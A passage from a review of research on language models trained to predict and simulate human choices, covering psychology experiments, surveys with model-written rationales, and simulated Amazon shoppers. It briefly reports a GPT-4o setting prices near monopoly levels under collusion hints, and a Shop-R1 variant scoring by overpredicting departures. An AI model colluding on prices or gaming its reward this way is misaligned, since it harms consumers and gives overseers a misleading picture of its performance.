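Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested that claim on 27 experiments, using eight smaller models that they had trained on Psych-101 in much the same way as Centaur. They removed more and more of the text and measured how much of the model's predictive ability remained:

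R = (ln k − loss on the reduced text) / (ln k − loss on the full text).

Here k is the number of options and ln k is the loss from guessing at random, which is 0.69 with two options. If a model's loss is 0.50 on the full text and 0.53 without the instructions, R is 0.16/0.19, or about 0.84, which is also the reported average for that condition.

| What the model could read | Average R |
|---|---|
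| Full text | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Past choices, with generic words in place of what the participant saw and won | −0.12 |
| Past choices only | −0.26 |

(In the last two conditions, the models still had a minimal statement of the available options.)

So Liu and Ding were right that the instructions matter little. But the models depended heavily on what participants saw and on the results of their choices, and the history alone was not enough. The earlier critics had each looked at only four tasks, and Oh and Gobet found that the critics' result does not hold on average.

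A model that merely lacked information could score zero by guessing. These models scored below zero, so the altered text must have misled them, perhaps because it looked unlike anything in their training. The drop therefore shows what the trained models rely on, but not how well past choices alone could predict the next one. Researchers could find that out by training a new model only on sequences of choices.

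Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of the earlier turns. Shuffling barely changed the models' predictions in a task where people picked the odd one out of three objects and each question was independent of the last. It did change the predictions in a task where each offer depended on the previous answer. The models had apparently learned when order matters, though the researchers tested only one task of each kind.

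### Predicting the next choice and acting alone

A model can predict a person's next choice well and still simulate people poorly. When Centaur predicts a choice, every earlier choice in the text comes from a real person. When it simulates a participant, it continues from its own choices, so one odd decision can lead to another.

Binz and colleagues tried this in three experiments and were satisfied with the results. In the horizon task, people choose between two slot machines either once or six times. With six turns, trying the less familiar machine early makes sense because the information can improve later choices. Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored about as much as they did.

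In another experiment, participants predicted how either other people or an artificial player would play economic games. Centaur predicted the people's choices correctly 64% of the time and the artificial player's 35% of the time. The participants had also found people easier to predict. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that this means the model "has picked up on some kind of things that are important for human cognition."

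Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, reached a different conclusion about the horizon task. They found that how often Centaur chose the better machine did not depend on the number of remaining turns as it does in people. Centaur's choices also did not improve as much as people's over the six turns. Such differences may not show up in the average reward.

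They also gave Centaur two slot machines that paid out 80% and 20% of the time, then swapped the odds after 50 turns. People notice and change machines within several turns. Centaur adjusted only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the same machine to the end. The original Llama switched more clearly, although it had been worse at predicting individual choices. The comparison data came from a standard formula for learning from rewards, not from people, but Centaur's failure to switch is still hard to dismiss.

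In the third test, Centaur had to sort cards by a hidden rule that changed without warning, a task it was not trained on. It made far more errors than people do, both by sticking to an old rule and by losing track of a correct one. *Centaur: A model without a theory* makes the related objection that Centaur has none of the basic limits of human cognition and so behaves implausibly when researchers make simple changes to an experiment.

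A researcher who wants to know how predictable people's behavior is can give Centaur those people's real choices, but a company that wants a simulated customer has no such record to supply, so the simulation may drift. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) did find Centaur's simulations useful for discovering theories, but in the task it used, each choice was independent of the last and participants never learned whether they had been right.

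### What larger models add

Centaur's size matters little for the experiments it was trained on. The eight models that Oh and Gobet compared most closely, which have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, had losses of 0.509 to 0.537 on new participants. Their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur had a loss of 0.524. Fine-tuning reduced the loss by 0.188 on average, while going from the smallest Qwen model to the largest reduced it by only 0.019.

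On 18 experiments from outside Psych-101, however, the same eight models ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the larger ones did clearly better. All fourteen fine-tuned models in the study beat the best untrained one, Qwen3-14B, on familiar experiments, but only three did on the new ones. This suggests that much of what they learned was specific to the experiments in the training data. It doesn't show that fine-tuning made them worse, because most of the fourteen were smaller than Qwen3-14B.

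Adding participants to the same experiments would probably not help much. For the largest Qwen model, successive doublings of the data reduced the loss by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. A wider range of experiments might help more, but Oh and Gobet did not test this. The 18 new experiments came from Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 that is 3.5 times as large.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) introduced that dataset in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, a follow-up to their work on Centaur. They found that assistant training makes models match human behavior less closely, across model families and sizes. This is one reason Oh and Gobet started from models without such training.

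### Games against another player

In a strategic game, the best choice depends on what the other players will do, so copying a habit should be less useful. *Training Large Language Models on Human Strategic Behavior* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, tested this on more than 2,400 two-player games in which each player had two options. The models read a description of each game and predicted the share of people who chose each option.

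Larger models generally did better, but none of the twelve that the thesis tested without fine-tuning matched traditional formulas such as the level-k quantal response model, which assumes that people think a limited number of steps ahead and make mistakes. In a common version, a level-1 player expects the opponent to choose at random, and a level-2 player expects to face a level-1 player. Each chooses an option with a probability proportional to exp(λ × expected payoff), so mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer, and a higher λ means fewer mistakes overall.

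Suppose Up gives you 8 points if your opponent goes left and nothing if they go right, while Down always gives you 3. Your opponent gets 3 points for going left and 5 for going right, whatever you do. With λ = 1, the predictions are as follows.

| Player | Expected chance that the opponent goes left | Expected payoff from Up | Chance of choosing Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 50% | 4.00 | 73% |
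| Level 2 | 12% | 0.95 | 11% |

If half of all players are at each level, 42% will choose Up. A fully rational player would never choose Up, because they would expect the opponent to go right. With only a few parameters fitted to human choices, this formula outperforms language models trained on a great deal of game theory.

The thesis then fine-tuned four models on the human percentages, and they became more accurate at predicting what people choose. As a secondary task, the models also played the games themselves. Their choices moved closer both to people's choices and to the Nash equilibrium, where neither player could gain by changing strategy alone.

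The models had mostly become less confident by the same amount in every game, whatever the payoffs, so this improvement is not clear evidence of transfer. A uniform drop in confidence can reduce a model's average error even if the model still treats easy and hard games alike. Similarly, the copies of GPT-4o that learned to bend rules may have improved largely by becoming more lenient in general.

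The thesis concludes that a model can come to agree with people without understanding what makes one situation different from another, and that standard scores may not reveal this. This is a fair warning about the secondary task, but it is weaker evidence about the main one, because a model can learn how other people play without adjusting its own strategy accordingly. It also doesn't support training on reasons, since a model trained on explanations could become less confident in all its answers in the same way.

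### Choices calculated from a theory

Training data can be calculated instead of collected from people. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) calculated the best strategies in simple economic games for two imaginary characters. One cares only about its own payoff, and the other also considers what would happen if everybody acted the same way. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each character's strategies and the reasoning behind them.

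The differences carried over to new situations. Both copies approved in principle of self-driving cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives. The self-interested copy became less willing to buy one when its family would be riding in it, while the moral copy did not change its answer. When setting prices against a competitor under instructions that hinted at collusion, the original GPT-4o charged close to a monopoly price, the self-interested copy charged less, and the moral copy charged the least.

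A small set of examples that consistently follow one principle can evidently change behavior well beyond the original games. Human choices are rarely that consistent. The training targets also included reasoning, so the result can't be credited to the choices alone, and the training was meant to make agents follow a theory rather than choose as people do.

### Models that only choose

A decision model is a newer kind of AI model that takes a situation and a list of options and returns a probability for each option in a single step, without writing anything first. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten decision models with eight language models on a household spending survey, a set of economic games and a field experiment with real job applicants.

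The four decision models that lead general benchmarks (Jev, D1 Ultra, Mammoth and Perplexity) reproduced the spread of human answers better than the language models did in all three settings. In the survey, most language models put so much probability on a few answers that giving every option the same probability would have matched people's answers more closely.

In the field experiment, applicants chose between an office job and a more flexible one at various wages. As the wage gap changed, people and the leading decision models shifted gradually from one job to the other, while the language models tended to switch all at once.

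Saxena and colleagues also measured how well each model found the most common answer. They drew one answer from the model and one from a person, and counted a win for the model when its answer was the more popular one among people. This measure rewards a model for ignoring less common answers. If 60% of people say yes, a model that always says yes wins 40% of the time, while one that says yes 60% of the time wins only 24%. The language models won more often than the leading decision models in the games, but neither kind was consistently ahead in the survey.

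Part of the decision models' advantage may come from reporting a probability for every option, while the language models had to give a single answer each time. Asking the language models for percentages might have narrowed the difference, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo on gambles. A prediction of 50% also doesn't necessarily mean that people are evenly divided, because a model may give the same figure when it has no information about what someone will do.

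Between 25% and 30% of the job applicants seem to have chosen at random because they were not paying attention, but almost none of the decision models did anything similar. Their developers had trained them for work such as sorting customer requests, where inattention would be a fault. Saxena and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the models on records of human choices, as Centaur's developers did with Llama.

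## Survey experiments: adding model-written reasons to 2.9 million answers

Centaur's training data included no reasons for people's choices. Kolluri and colleagues' data from survey experiments also lacked reasons, so they used a language model to write them. They tried prompting, choice-only fine-tuning, rationale fine-tuning and preference optimization on the same data.

### The answers and the reasons

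In a survey experiment, researchers show different people different versions of a text and then ask them all the same questions. One text in the dataset describes Emily, the daughter of factory workers, who will attend a highly ranked private university without going into debt. Participants rated how likely they would be to recommend history on a scale from 1 to 6.

The dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. The experiments all come from Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences, an American program that runs academics' experiments on nationally representative samples. An AI agent wrote code to turn each study's files into plain text and succeeded with 210 of 321 studies. The agent checked only that the code ran and produced some output, so a few errors may remain. These should affect all the methods alike.

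Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned two open models from 2024, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-14B, and released the fine-tuned versions as Socrates. The models predicted a person's answer from their demographic profile, the text they saw and the question. The researchers trained the models on 170 studies and held out the other 40 for testing.

OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini wrote the rationales for fine-tuning. It received each profile, question and true answer, and had to write at most five sentences predicting the answer without quoting, paraphrasing or relying on it. The model being fine-tuned then learned to write the rationale and then the answer.

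In one example, a very conservative respondent gave an electric Hyundai the lowest rating, 1 out of 5. GPT-4o-mini's explanation cited the price, the needs of a family of four and a presumed skepticism about climate change. It ended, "Overall, these factors suggest a negative response to the product", which nearly gives away the answer it was supposed to hide. GPT-4o-mini also had only the profile to work with, so it had no way to identify a reason missing from the profile, such as an earlier Hyundai that had broken down.

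### Studies the models had never seen

The results for the 40 test studies were as follows. Individual accuracy is in percent, and a lower distribution distance is better.

| Method | Llama: distance | Llama: accuracy | Qwen: distance | Qwen: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct answer | 0.219 | 70.3 | 0.205 | 72.9 |
| Untrained, five other people's answers in the prompt | 0.212 | 68.9 | 0.196 | 71.9 |
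| Untrained, prompted reasoning | 0.174 | 69.8 | 0.166 | 72.7 |
| Fine-tuned on choices only | 0.153 | 69.1 | 0.151 | 69.5 |
| Fine-tuned on choices with rationales | 0.165 | 67.5 | 0.164 | 67.6 |

Choice-only fine-tuning came closest to the human distributions, and adding rationales made both models worse. With rationales, fine-tuned Qwen was only 0.002 better than Qwen prompted to reason without fine-tuning, which means very little because each figure comes from a single run. The drop from adding rationales is more convincing because it was about the same size in both models.

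Rationales also lowered individual accuracy. That can be the price of a better distribution, but here the distribution got worse too.

Prompted reasoning did unusually well in this experiment, cutting the distance by about a fifth for both open models. Both started worse than a uniform guess, which scored 0.203, so they had plenty of room to improve. GPT-4o started at 0.174 and improved only to 0.169 with reasoning. It did better, at 0.161, when given five other people's answers to a similar question.

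Other survey tests found less benefit. In *SocioBench* (2025), asking Qwen3 models to give a reason with each answer slightly lowered their accuracy. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center test in which simulated answers matched people's about equally often at low, medium and high reasoning settings. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that reasoning narrowed the spread of simulated answers, apparently because each trace committed the model to a single justification. It recommends direct answers when researchers want to reproduce the variety in people's answers.

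### New parts of familiar studies

Researchers often have earlier data on the subject they want to simulate. For example, someone who has tested several ways of reducing hostility between political parties may want to predict how well a new one would work. To imitate this situation, Kolluri and colleagues trained Llama on 75% of the conditions (versions of the text) in each study and tested it on the rest. In a separate run, they held back a quarter of the questions instead. Rationales now improved the predicted distributions of answers.

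| Method | New conditions: distance | New conditions: accuracy | New questions: distance | New questions: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.219 | 71.0 | 0.224 | 71.7 |
| Choices only | 0.077 | 74.2 | 0.125 | 71.7 |
| Choices with rationales | 0.063 | 71.9 | 0.114 | 69.9 |

Rationales also brought the distributions closer when the models trained on some of the people in a study and predicted the others. They made little difference when the same models predicted entirely new studies. Rationales improved the distributions in all three tests on familiar studies, so luck is a less likely explanation. But they reduced individual accuracy by about two points in both comparisons in the table.

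Kolluri and colleagues also estimated how closely a model could be expected to match the human answers. They resampled those answers many times and measured each resample's distance from the original. The average distance was 0.090 for the new conditions, and the predictions of both fine-tuned models were closer than that. The researchers conclude that the predictions were about as close to the human answers as another sample of people would have been.

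That limit looks too high, however, because SocSci210 has about 480 answers for each combination of condition and question. Resampling 480 evenly divided yes-or-no answers would typically shift the result by only 0.02. A shift of 0.09 would be typical with about 20 answers. Some experiments do divide their participants among many versions, but unless most experiments did, the models had more room to improve than the limit suggests.

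### Why the result might reverse

Kolluri and colleagues do not explain why rationales helped in familiar studies and hurt in new ones, so the explanations here are conjecture.

The most plausible explanation is that a reason-first model has to predict which reasons people are likely to have. In a familiar study, it has been trained on many rationales for recommending history or not, and has learned roughly how common each kind is. In a new study, it has to predict the mix without such examples. The Hyundai example suggests that a wrong prediction could matter a lot. When a rationale ends by nearly stating the answer, choosing the answer is trivial, so the model's success depends almost entirely on writing the right mix of rationales.

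The sampling temperature may also have contributed. Kolluri and colleagues ran all the open models at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely answers even more likely. At that setting, a model that had correctly learned that 70% of people say yes would say yes about 80% of the time. In familiar studies, where the choice-only model had learned the distributions fairly well, this could account for much of its remaining error, and variety in the written reasons might restore some of the lost spread. In new studies, the choice-only Llama's answers already varied about as much as people's (a standard deviation of 0.195 against 0.192), so there was little spread to restore. Running both models again at a temperature of 1 would be an easy way to test this explanation.

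A third possibility is that the answer was too small a part of the training text, but this explains only half of the pattern. The Hyundai rationale has about 110 words, and the answer is a single digit. If every token counted equally in training, as is usual, the answer made up less than 1% of what the model learned to write. That could easily weaken its predictions for new studies, but it should also have weakened them for familiar ones.

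Kolluri and colleagues generated the rationales with GPT-4o-mini rather than GPT-4o to save money. They argue in a footnote that this probably made little difference because the model was given the answer. They are less sure in their discussion of limitations, where they suggest that a stronger reasoning model such as o3 might write more useful rationales. Giving the model the answer ensures that its rationale leads to the right choice, but not that anyone would have chosen for that reason. Still, using a weak model to write the rationales would not by itself explain why the same kind of rationale helped in one setting and hurt in the other.

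The experiment also did not test training with the answer placed before the reason. In Wadhwa and colleagues' tests on common-sense questions, rationales helped more in that order. It would also have let the Socrates models predict answers without having to generate a reason for each respondent. The negative result on new studies therefore applies to reasons written by a small model and placed before the answer.

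### Learning from pairs of answers

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one than it was in the original model. Kolluri and colleagues paired the respondent's own answer (preferred) with a different answer that someone else had given to the same question in the same condition (rejected).

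On new studies, DPO had the highest individual accuracy of any method, at 72.6% for Llama and 74.0% for Qwen, but its distribution distances (0.185 and 0.181) were worse than those of prompted reasoning. DPO also had the best accuracy on new questions in familiar studies. On new conditions, its accuracy was 71.2%, three percentage points below choice-only fine-tuning.

DPO raised Qwen's accuracy by 1.1 points, while choice-only fine-tuning lowered it by 3.4, so most of DPO's lead came from the choice-only model getting worse. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that DPO did well because the pairs taught the models how people with different profiles differ, which may be part of the reason.

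DPO also favors common answers, which helps individual accuracy even if the model learns nothing about individuals. Suppose 70% of people say yes and their profiles give no clue to who they are. "Yes" is then the preferred answer in 70% of the pairs, and the DPO loss is lowest when

new odds of "yes" = old odds × (0.7 / 0.3)^(1/β),

where β controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behavior. With β at 0.1, a common setting, a model that began at 50% would end up saying yes more than 99.9% of the time. Training usually stops well before that point, but it pushes the model in that direction. Choice-only training would stop at 70%.

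Ziaei used the same kind of pairs on the World Values Survey, and the results fit this explanation. DPO raised exact-match accuracy by 14.6 points for Qwen 3.5 9B and by 8.2 points for Tulu 3 70B, but the spread of answers shrank in both models. Choice-only fine-tuning raised Qwen's accuracy almost as much (14.5 points) and reduced the spread about half as much.

The Tulu model kept only 11% of the spread in Nigerians' answers, whereas Ziaei estimates that an ideal predictor given the same short profiles would have kept about 31% on average. The model predicted "never" for all 1,544 respondents when asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-4o did the same without any survey training, so DPO was not the only cause.

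### The Socrates models against newer ones

In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested the Socrates models and the leading models of 2026 on a personality questionnaire. The models saw only a person's demographics in one test and all of the person's other answers in another.

| Model | Demographics: exact match | Demographics: distance | Other answers: exact match | Other answers: distance |
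|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates Llama, choices only | 24.0% | 0.55 | 24.0% | 0.67 |
| Socrates Qwen, choices only | 23.8% | 0.69 | 26.2% | 0.69 |
| Socrates Qwen, DPO | 23.9% | 1.01 | 37.8% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 0.73 | 49.0% | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.4% | 0.88 | 48.0% | 0.40 |

Given only demographics, both choice-only models came closer to the human distribution than any of the 14 general-purpose models compared, including some far larger ones. But they predicted individuals' answers less accurately. When the models were given a person's other answers, the newer ones were far ahead on both measures.

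The choice-only models hardly benefited from those answers, probably because they had trained only on demographics. Centaur had a similar difficulty with long personal histories. The DPO version of Qwen made better use of the answers, so choice-only training seems to have reduced the model's general ability to use information in a prompt. Huang and colleagues did not test a version trained on rationales.

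Results from a newer model, Chiron, suggest that training on answers alone can also reduce the exaggerated effects common in simulated experiments. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), who describe Chiron in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, often had no access to individual answers, so they created artificial respondents whose answers matched each experiment's published averages, spread and effects. On experiments that Chiron had not seen, its effect sizes were off by 0.22 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.25 to 3.90 for leading general-purpose models. Its training targets did not include written reasons, but the comparison was with prompted models, so it does not show whether reasons would have improved Chiron further.

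### Is a language model necessary?

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) points out that researchers have compared Socrates, Centaur and similar models mainly with other language models and simple guesses. In *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation*, Suh, Moon and Chang (2025) tried GEMS, a much smaller kind of model that learns from who gave which answers and makes little use of the text of the questions.

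GEMS represents a survey as a network. Each person, demographic group and answer option is a point, and links connect people to their groups and to the options they chose. Every point has a list of numbers, which the model updates twice using the numbers of the points linked to it. People who answer alike therefore end up with similar numbers. To predict an answer, the model multiplies the person's numbers z_u by those of each option z_c, adds up the products and turns the totals into probabilities:

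p(c | u) = exp(z_u · z_c / τ) / Σ_k exp(z_u · z_k / τ).

The sum runs over the options k for that question, and τ is a learned setting that controls how even the probabilities are. Training repeatedly hides some of the links, and the model learns to predict them. If people who chose one option tend to choose another, the model can learn this without using the text of either option.

A new question has no links yet, so GEMS relies partly on a language model for it. A simple formula converts the language model's internal representation of each option's text into the numbers that GEMS uses.

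Suh and colleagues tested it on OpinionQA, a collection of Pew opinion polls, and on the Twin-2K-500 data that Peng and colleagues used for their digital twins. The table gives the percentage of answers that the best version of each kind of model predicted exactly.

| Task | OpinionQA: GEMS | OpinionQA: fine-tuned language model | Twin-2K-500: GEMS | Twin-2K-500: fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
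| Missing answers from known people | 57.00 | 56.76 | 66.62 | 66.36 |
| New people | 50.73 | 50.49 | 62.50 | 61.85 |
| New questions | 50.13 | 51.83 | 60.37 | 60.84 |

A third dataset, from a grammar and logic test, showed the same pattern, with GEMS very slightly ahead on familiar questions and behind on new ones. Results on new questions typically varied by about two points on the first two datasets and by four or five on the third, depending on which questions the researchers held out. GEMS had 420,000 weights on OpinionQA, compared with about 7 billion for the best language model there, and needed around a hundredth of the computing time.

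Newer models that were prompted without fine-tuning were less accurate than both GEMS and the fine-tuned language models, even when they reasoned. Given eight of a person's other answers, Gemini 3 Flash filled in missing OpinionQA answers with 50.5% accuracy, or 52.8% with reasoning. Reasoning also raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by one to two percentage points.

For new people, even XGBoost reached 50.16% on OpinionQA, using only demographics and learning each question separately. The three methods are very different but scored within about half a point of one another, so demographics probably contain little more that any model could use. A rationale that GPT-4o-mini writes from the same demographics can hardly add information about the person, though it might help a model use the information they already contain.

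GEMS is less of a challenge to the Socrates models than these figures suggest. Suh and colleagues did not run it on SocSci210 or compare it with rationale fine-tuning. It works best for filling gaps in an existing survey, but a researcher planning a new experiment needs predictions for texts and questions that nobody has responded to yet. On new questions, GEMS depends on a language model and still does slightly worse.

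Suh and colleagues also measured only accuracy, not how well the spread of answers matched people's. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) compared language models with conventional prediction models and found that both gave answers that varied too little. The language models predicted individuals' answers less accurately, but the spread of their answers was more realistic.

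## Online shopping: predicting the next click with and without reasons

A shopper's search determines which products appear, and therefore what they can click next. A simulated shopper has to reproduce this sequence of actions, unlike a simulated respondent, who can answer each question separately. Lu and colleagues, at Northeastern University and Amazon, found that synthetic rationales usually helped models do this, but the evidence looks weaker when one checks which actions the models got right.

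### Amazon sessions with reasons added

Lu and colleagues' dataset, ShopCART, contains 230,965 actions from 31,865 Amazon sessions. The 3,526 shoppers had joined a beta test and agreed to the data collection. Every session starts with a search and ends with either a purchase (4,432 sessions) or the shopper closing the window (27,433). The model reads a simplified text version of each page and predicts whether the shopper will click a particular element, submit a search, or leave. The researchers score its predictions by exact match.

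The logs don't record shoppers' reasons, so Lu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a short reason for each action, based on the page and the action. They gave it examples from recorded sessions in which real customers thought aloud while shopping. For a click on the filter for four stars and up, it might write that the shopper wants something comfortable and is looking for high ratings.

The prompt gave Claude one reason in advance, that shoppers leave because they have not found a product they want. A shopper who was only checking a price or meant to come back later would get the same explanation.

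The reason-trained models learned to write the reason first and then the action. In testing, they read the shopper's real earlier actions together with Claude's reasons for them, wrote their own reason and predicted the next action. The choice-only models had no reasons in training or testing. Any gain could therefore come from training on reasons, from reading reasons for earlier actions, or from writing one before acting. Lu and colleagues say their two-step format makes it hard to run a reason-trained model without its reasoning, a test that would have helped separate these effects.

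Claude's reasons for earlier actions may also have hinted at what the shopper did later. The prompt says that Claude will be given "a customer's shopping journey" and asks for a reason for each action in it, so Claude may have seen the whole session at once.

### Six models, with and without rationales

Most of the improvement came from training on the actions. The best prompted model, DeepSeek-R1, matched 11.86% of actions. Qwen2.5-7B matched only 4.25% when prompted but 16.67% after fine-tuning on actions alone. The effect of adding rationales to this training varied widely between models.

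| Model | Actions matched: choices only | Actions matched: with rationales | Purchase F1: choices only | Purchase F1: with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.67% | 17.26% | 26.92% | 33.86% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.53% | 11.88% | 22.88% | 28.52% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.03% | 16.06% | 5.67% | 27.69% |
| Mistral 7B | 14.17% | 15.84% | 17.99% | 30.12% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.31% | 15.77% | 4.73% | 33.99% |
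| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.13% | 7.53% | 10.44% | 15.08% |

Adding rationales to the training data raised accuracy by an average of just over two points, but two of the six models got worse, and the paper reports those two only in its appendix. The two models that had learned least from actions alone gained the most. When trained without rationales, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored only a third as much as the 3B version, which suggests that its training on actions alone went badly.

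The last two columns show how well each model predicted whether a session would end in a purchase. The F1 score is twice the number of correctly predicted purchases, divided by the number of predicted purchases plus the number of real ones. Rationales raised the F1 score in all six models, so this benefit looks more consistent than the gain in accuracy.

Prompted models, by contrast, bought too often and carried on when the real shopper would have left. They also used filters too much and rarely revised a search, whereas shoppers searched 2.82 times per session on average, over seven times as often as they used a filter. After a shopper searched for "tee conector", the fine-tuned Qwen model correctly predicted a new search with the typo fixed, but Claude predicted a click on a product. Lu and colleagues suspect that developers have tuned these models to complete tasks, since the usual tests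 for web agents reward a finished purchase.

### What a model could score by always leaving

*ShopMind* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later used the published ShopCART test set, which has 357 sessions and 1,149 actions to predict. One model it tested seems to have predicted at nearly every step that the shopper would leave. That model was right 28.02% of the time and never correctly predicted a purchase. Its scores imply that 322 of the test sessions ended with the shopper leaving and 35 with a purchase.

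If Lu and colleagues used the same test set, a rule of always predicting that the shopper leaves would be more accurate than every model in their table. They average accuracy by session, which gives actions in short sessions more weight and would probably help the rule further. The rule would be useless as a simulator because every customer would give up after the first search. If accuracy ranks such a rule first, it can't be used to tell whether reasons make a simulated shopper more realistic.

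The small test set also makes some of the differences hard to interpret. The 0.59 points that Qwen2.5-7B gained from rationales would amount to about seven predictions. Predicting a purchase at the end of every session would give an F1 score of 18%, so DeepSeek-R1's 20.01% is only slightly better than this simple rule. Most of the models fine-tuned with rationales scored clearly higher, although 35 purchases is a small sample.

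### Shoppers who gave their own reasons

For *OPeRA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected reasons from the shoppers themselves. They recruited 84 people to install a browser extension and shop on Amazon as usual for four weeks, and 51 of them contributed at least one session. After certain kinds of action, shoppers had an 8% chance of getting a pop-up request to explain what they had just done. The shoppers also completed a survey about their background, personality and shopping habits, and some gave an interview.

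The full dataset has 28,904 actions and 604 reasons. Two-thirds of the actions are scrolls. After the researchers removed those and other uninformative actions, 5,856 actions and 207 reasons remained, or about one reason for every 28 actions.

Wang and colleagues first prompted models with and without the shoppers' earlier reasons. Removing the reasons lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 22.06% to 21.28% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 10.75% to 10.08%. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 improved slightly without them. Wang and colleagues write that removing reasons consistently hurts most models, but each change amounts to about seven or fewer of the 902 test predictions. A large effect would have been surprising because the data contain so few reasons.

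Lu and colleagues then repeated their fine-tuning on OPeRA. Qwen2.5-7B matched 32.04% of actions when trained without reasons and 35.14% with them, and its F1 score for predicting how sessions ended rose from 71.38% to 75.85%. This is better evidence for rationales than the ShopCART result. The accuracy gain is about 28 more correct predictions, and always predicting that the shopper leaves would score only 4.4% on this test set.

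However, the shoppers' own words contributed little to the gain. *Customer-R1* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pair of accuracies and explains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote reasons for the roughly 96% of actions that lacked one. Since the figures match and the two papers share several authors, they almost certainly describe the same experiment rather than confirm each other.

No published study of shopping seems to have trained one model on shoppers' own rationales and another on synthetic rationales for the same actions. Lu and colleagues list the lack of a test on authentic human reasoning as a limitation. OPeRA's 207 reasons would be enough for a small first attempt, which could train one copy of a model on the actions with the shoppers' explanations and another on the same actions with Claude's. DiSorbo and colleagues used only 50 explanations per scenario, although those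 all concerned the same decision.

### Rewarding a confident reason

A model trained on Claude's rationales may also be limited by Claude's guesses about shoppers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Shop-R1*, tried to avoid this with reinforcement learning, using GRPO, the algorithm Zhu and colleagues had used for gambles. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on actions with Claude's rationales, then let it write its own reasons and rewarded the results.

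A correctly formatted response earns 0.5 points, and the right type of action earns another 0.3. Clicks and searches can also earn small bonuses for filling in the required details, and a much larger bonus of 1,000 times the overlap between the predicted and actual button name or search text, if that overlap is high enough. A correct prediction that the shopper will leave earns at most 0.8 points plus whatever the reason earns, because leaving has no details to predict.

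The reward for the reason depends on how certain the model was while writing it. At each word, the model assigns probabilities to its whole vocabulary, and the reward is higher the further those probabilities are from an even spread. Nobody checks whether the reason is true of the shopper, and a stock phrase could score very well.

Shop-R1 matched 27.72% of actions in a different selection from ShopCART, while supervised fine-tuning alone matched 16.76%.

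| Real action | Number in test set | Supervised fine-tuning | Shop-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 690 | 4.93% | 7.39% |
| Search | 677 | 3.84% | 7.53% |
| Leave | 512 | 49.80% | 81.84% |

These percentages amount to about 206 more correct predictions, about 164 of which were for shoppers leaving. Always predicting "leave" would have scored 27.25%, half a point less than Shop-R1. A version with 0.5 billion parameters also reached 27.72%, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it did so almost entirely by overpredicting departures. Overall accuracy understates how well the larger version simulates shoppers, because it roughly doubled the share of searches it predicted correctly. It still missed more than nine in ten clicks and searches.

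The size of the bonus may matter less than it appears, because GRPO compares attempts at the same prediction and divides the differences in their rewards by the spread of rewards among them. When the shopper left, attempts that predict this earn 0.3 points more than the others, but the division turns this small difference into a strong training signal. A bonus of 1,000 points has no effect on a search that none of the attempts predicts correctly.

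Removing the reward for the reason lowered accuracy only from 27.72% to 26.93% and made the model slightly better at predicting the type of action. Zhang and colleagues never removed the reasons themselves, so we can't tell much from Shop-R1's improvement about whether a shopper model needs to write them.

The method also raised accuracy on a version of OPeRA that kept the scrolls, from 20.23% to 38.44%. Zhang, Gesi and colleagues (2025), in *See, Think, Act*, added screenshots of the pages, again started from rationales written by Claude, and raised accuracy from 24.16% to 44.57%. Scrolls made up 545 of the 1,508 test actions, and the researchers had merged consecutive scrolls and dropped their direction. If a scroll needs no further details to count as correct, always predicting a scroll would score 36.1%. The text-only model beats that by only about 2 points, and the model with screenshots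 beats it by about 8.

### Personas and missing reasons

Customer-R1 gave the model a description of each shopper, taken from the OPeRA surveys and interviews. Each action earned either the full reward or none, and the weights were much higher for searches and difficult clicks than for leaving. Wang and colleagues tested it with and without personas and reasons, along with simpler kinds of training on the same Qwen2.5-7B model. The table gives the percentage of actions matched and the F1 score for how sessions ended.

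| Training | Actions: full version | Actions: no persona | Actions: no reasons | Ending: full version | Ending: no persona | Ending: no reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted) | 7.32 | 10.20 | 4.10 | 41.11 | 35.88 | 38.78 |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.72 | 26.27 | 12.64 | 40.51 | 32.46 | 44.25 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.14 | 35.37 | 32.04 | 75.85 | 60.95 | 71.38 |
| Both (Customer-R1) | 39.58 | 37.80 | 34.15 | 79.45 | 59.73 | 67.37 |

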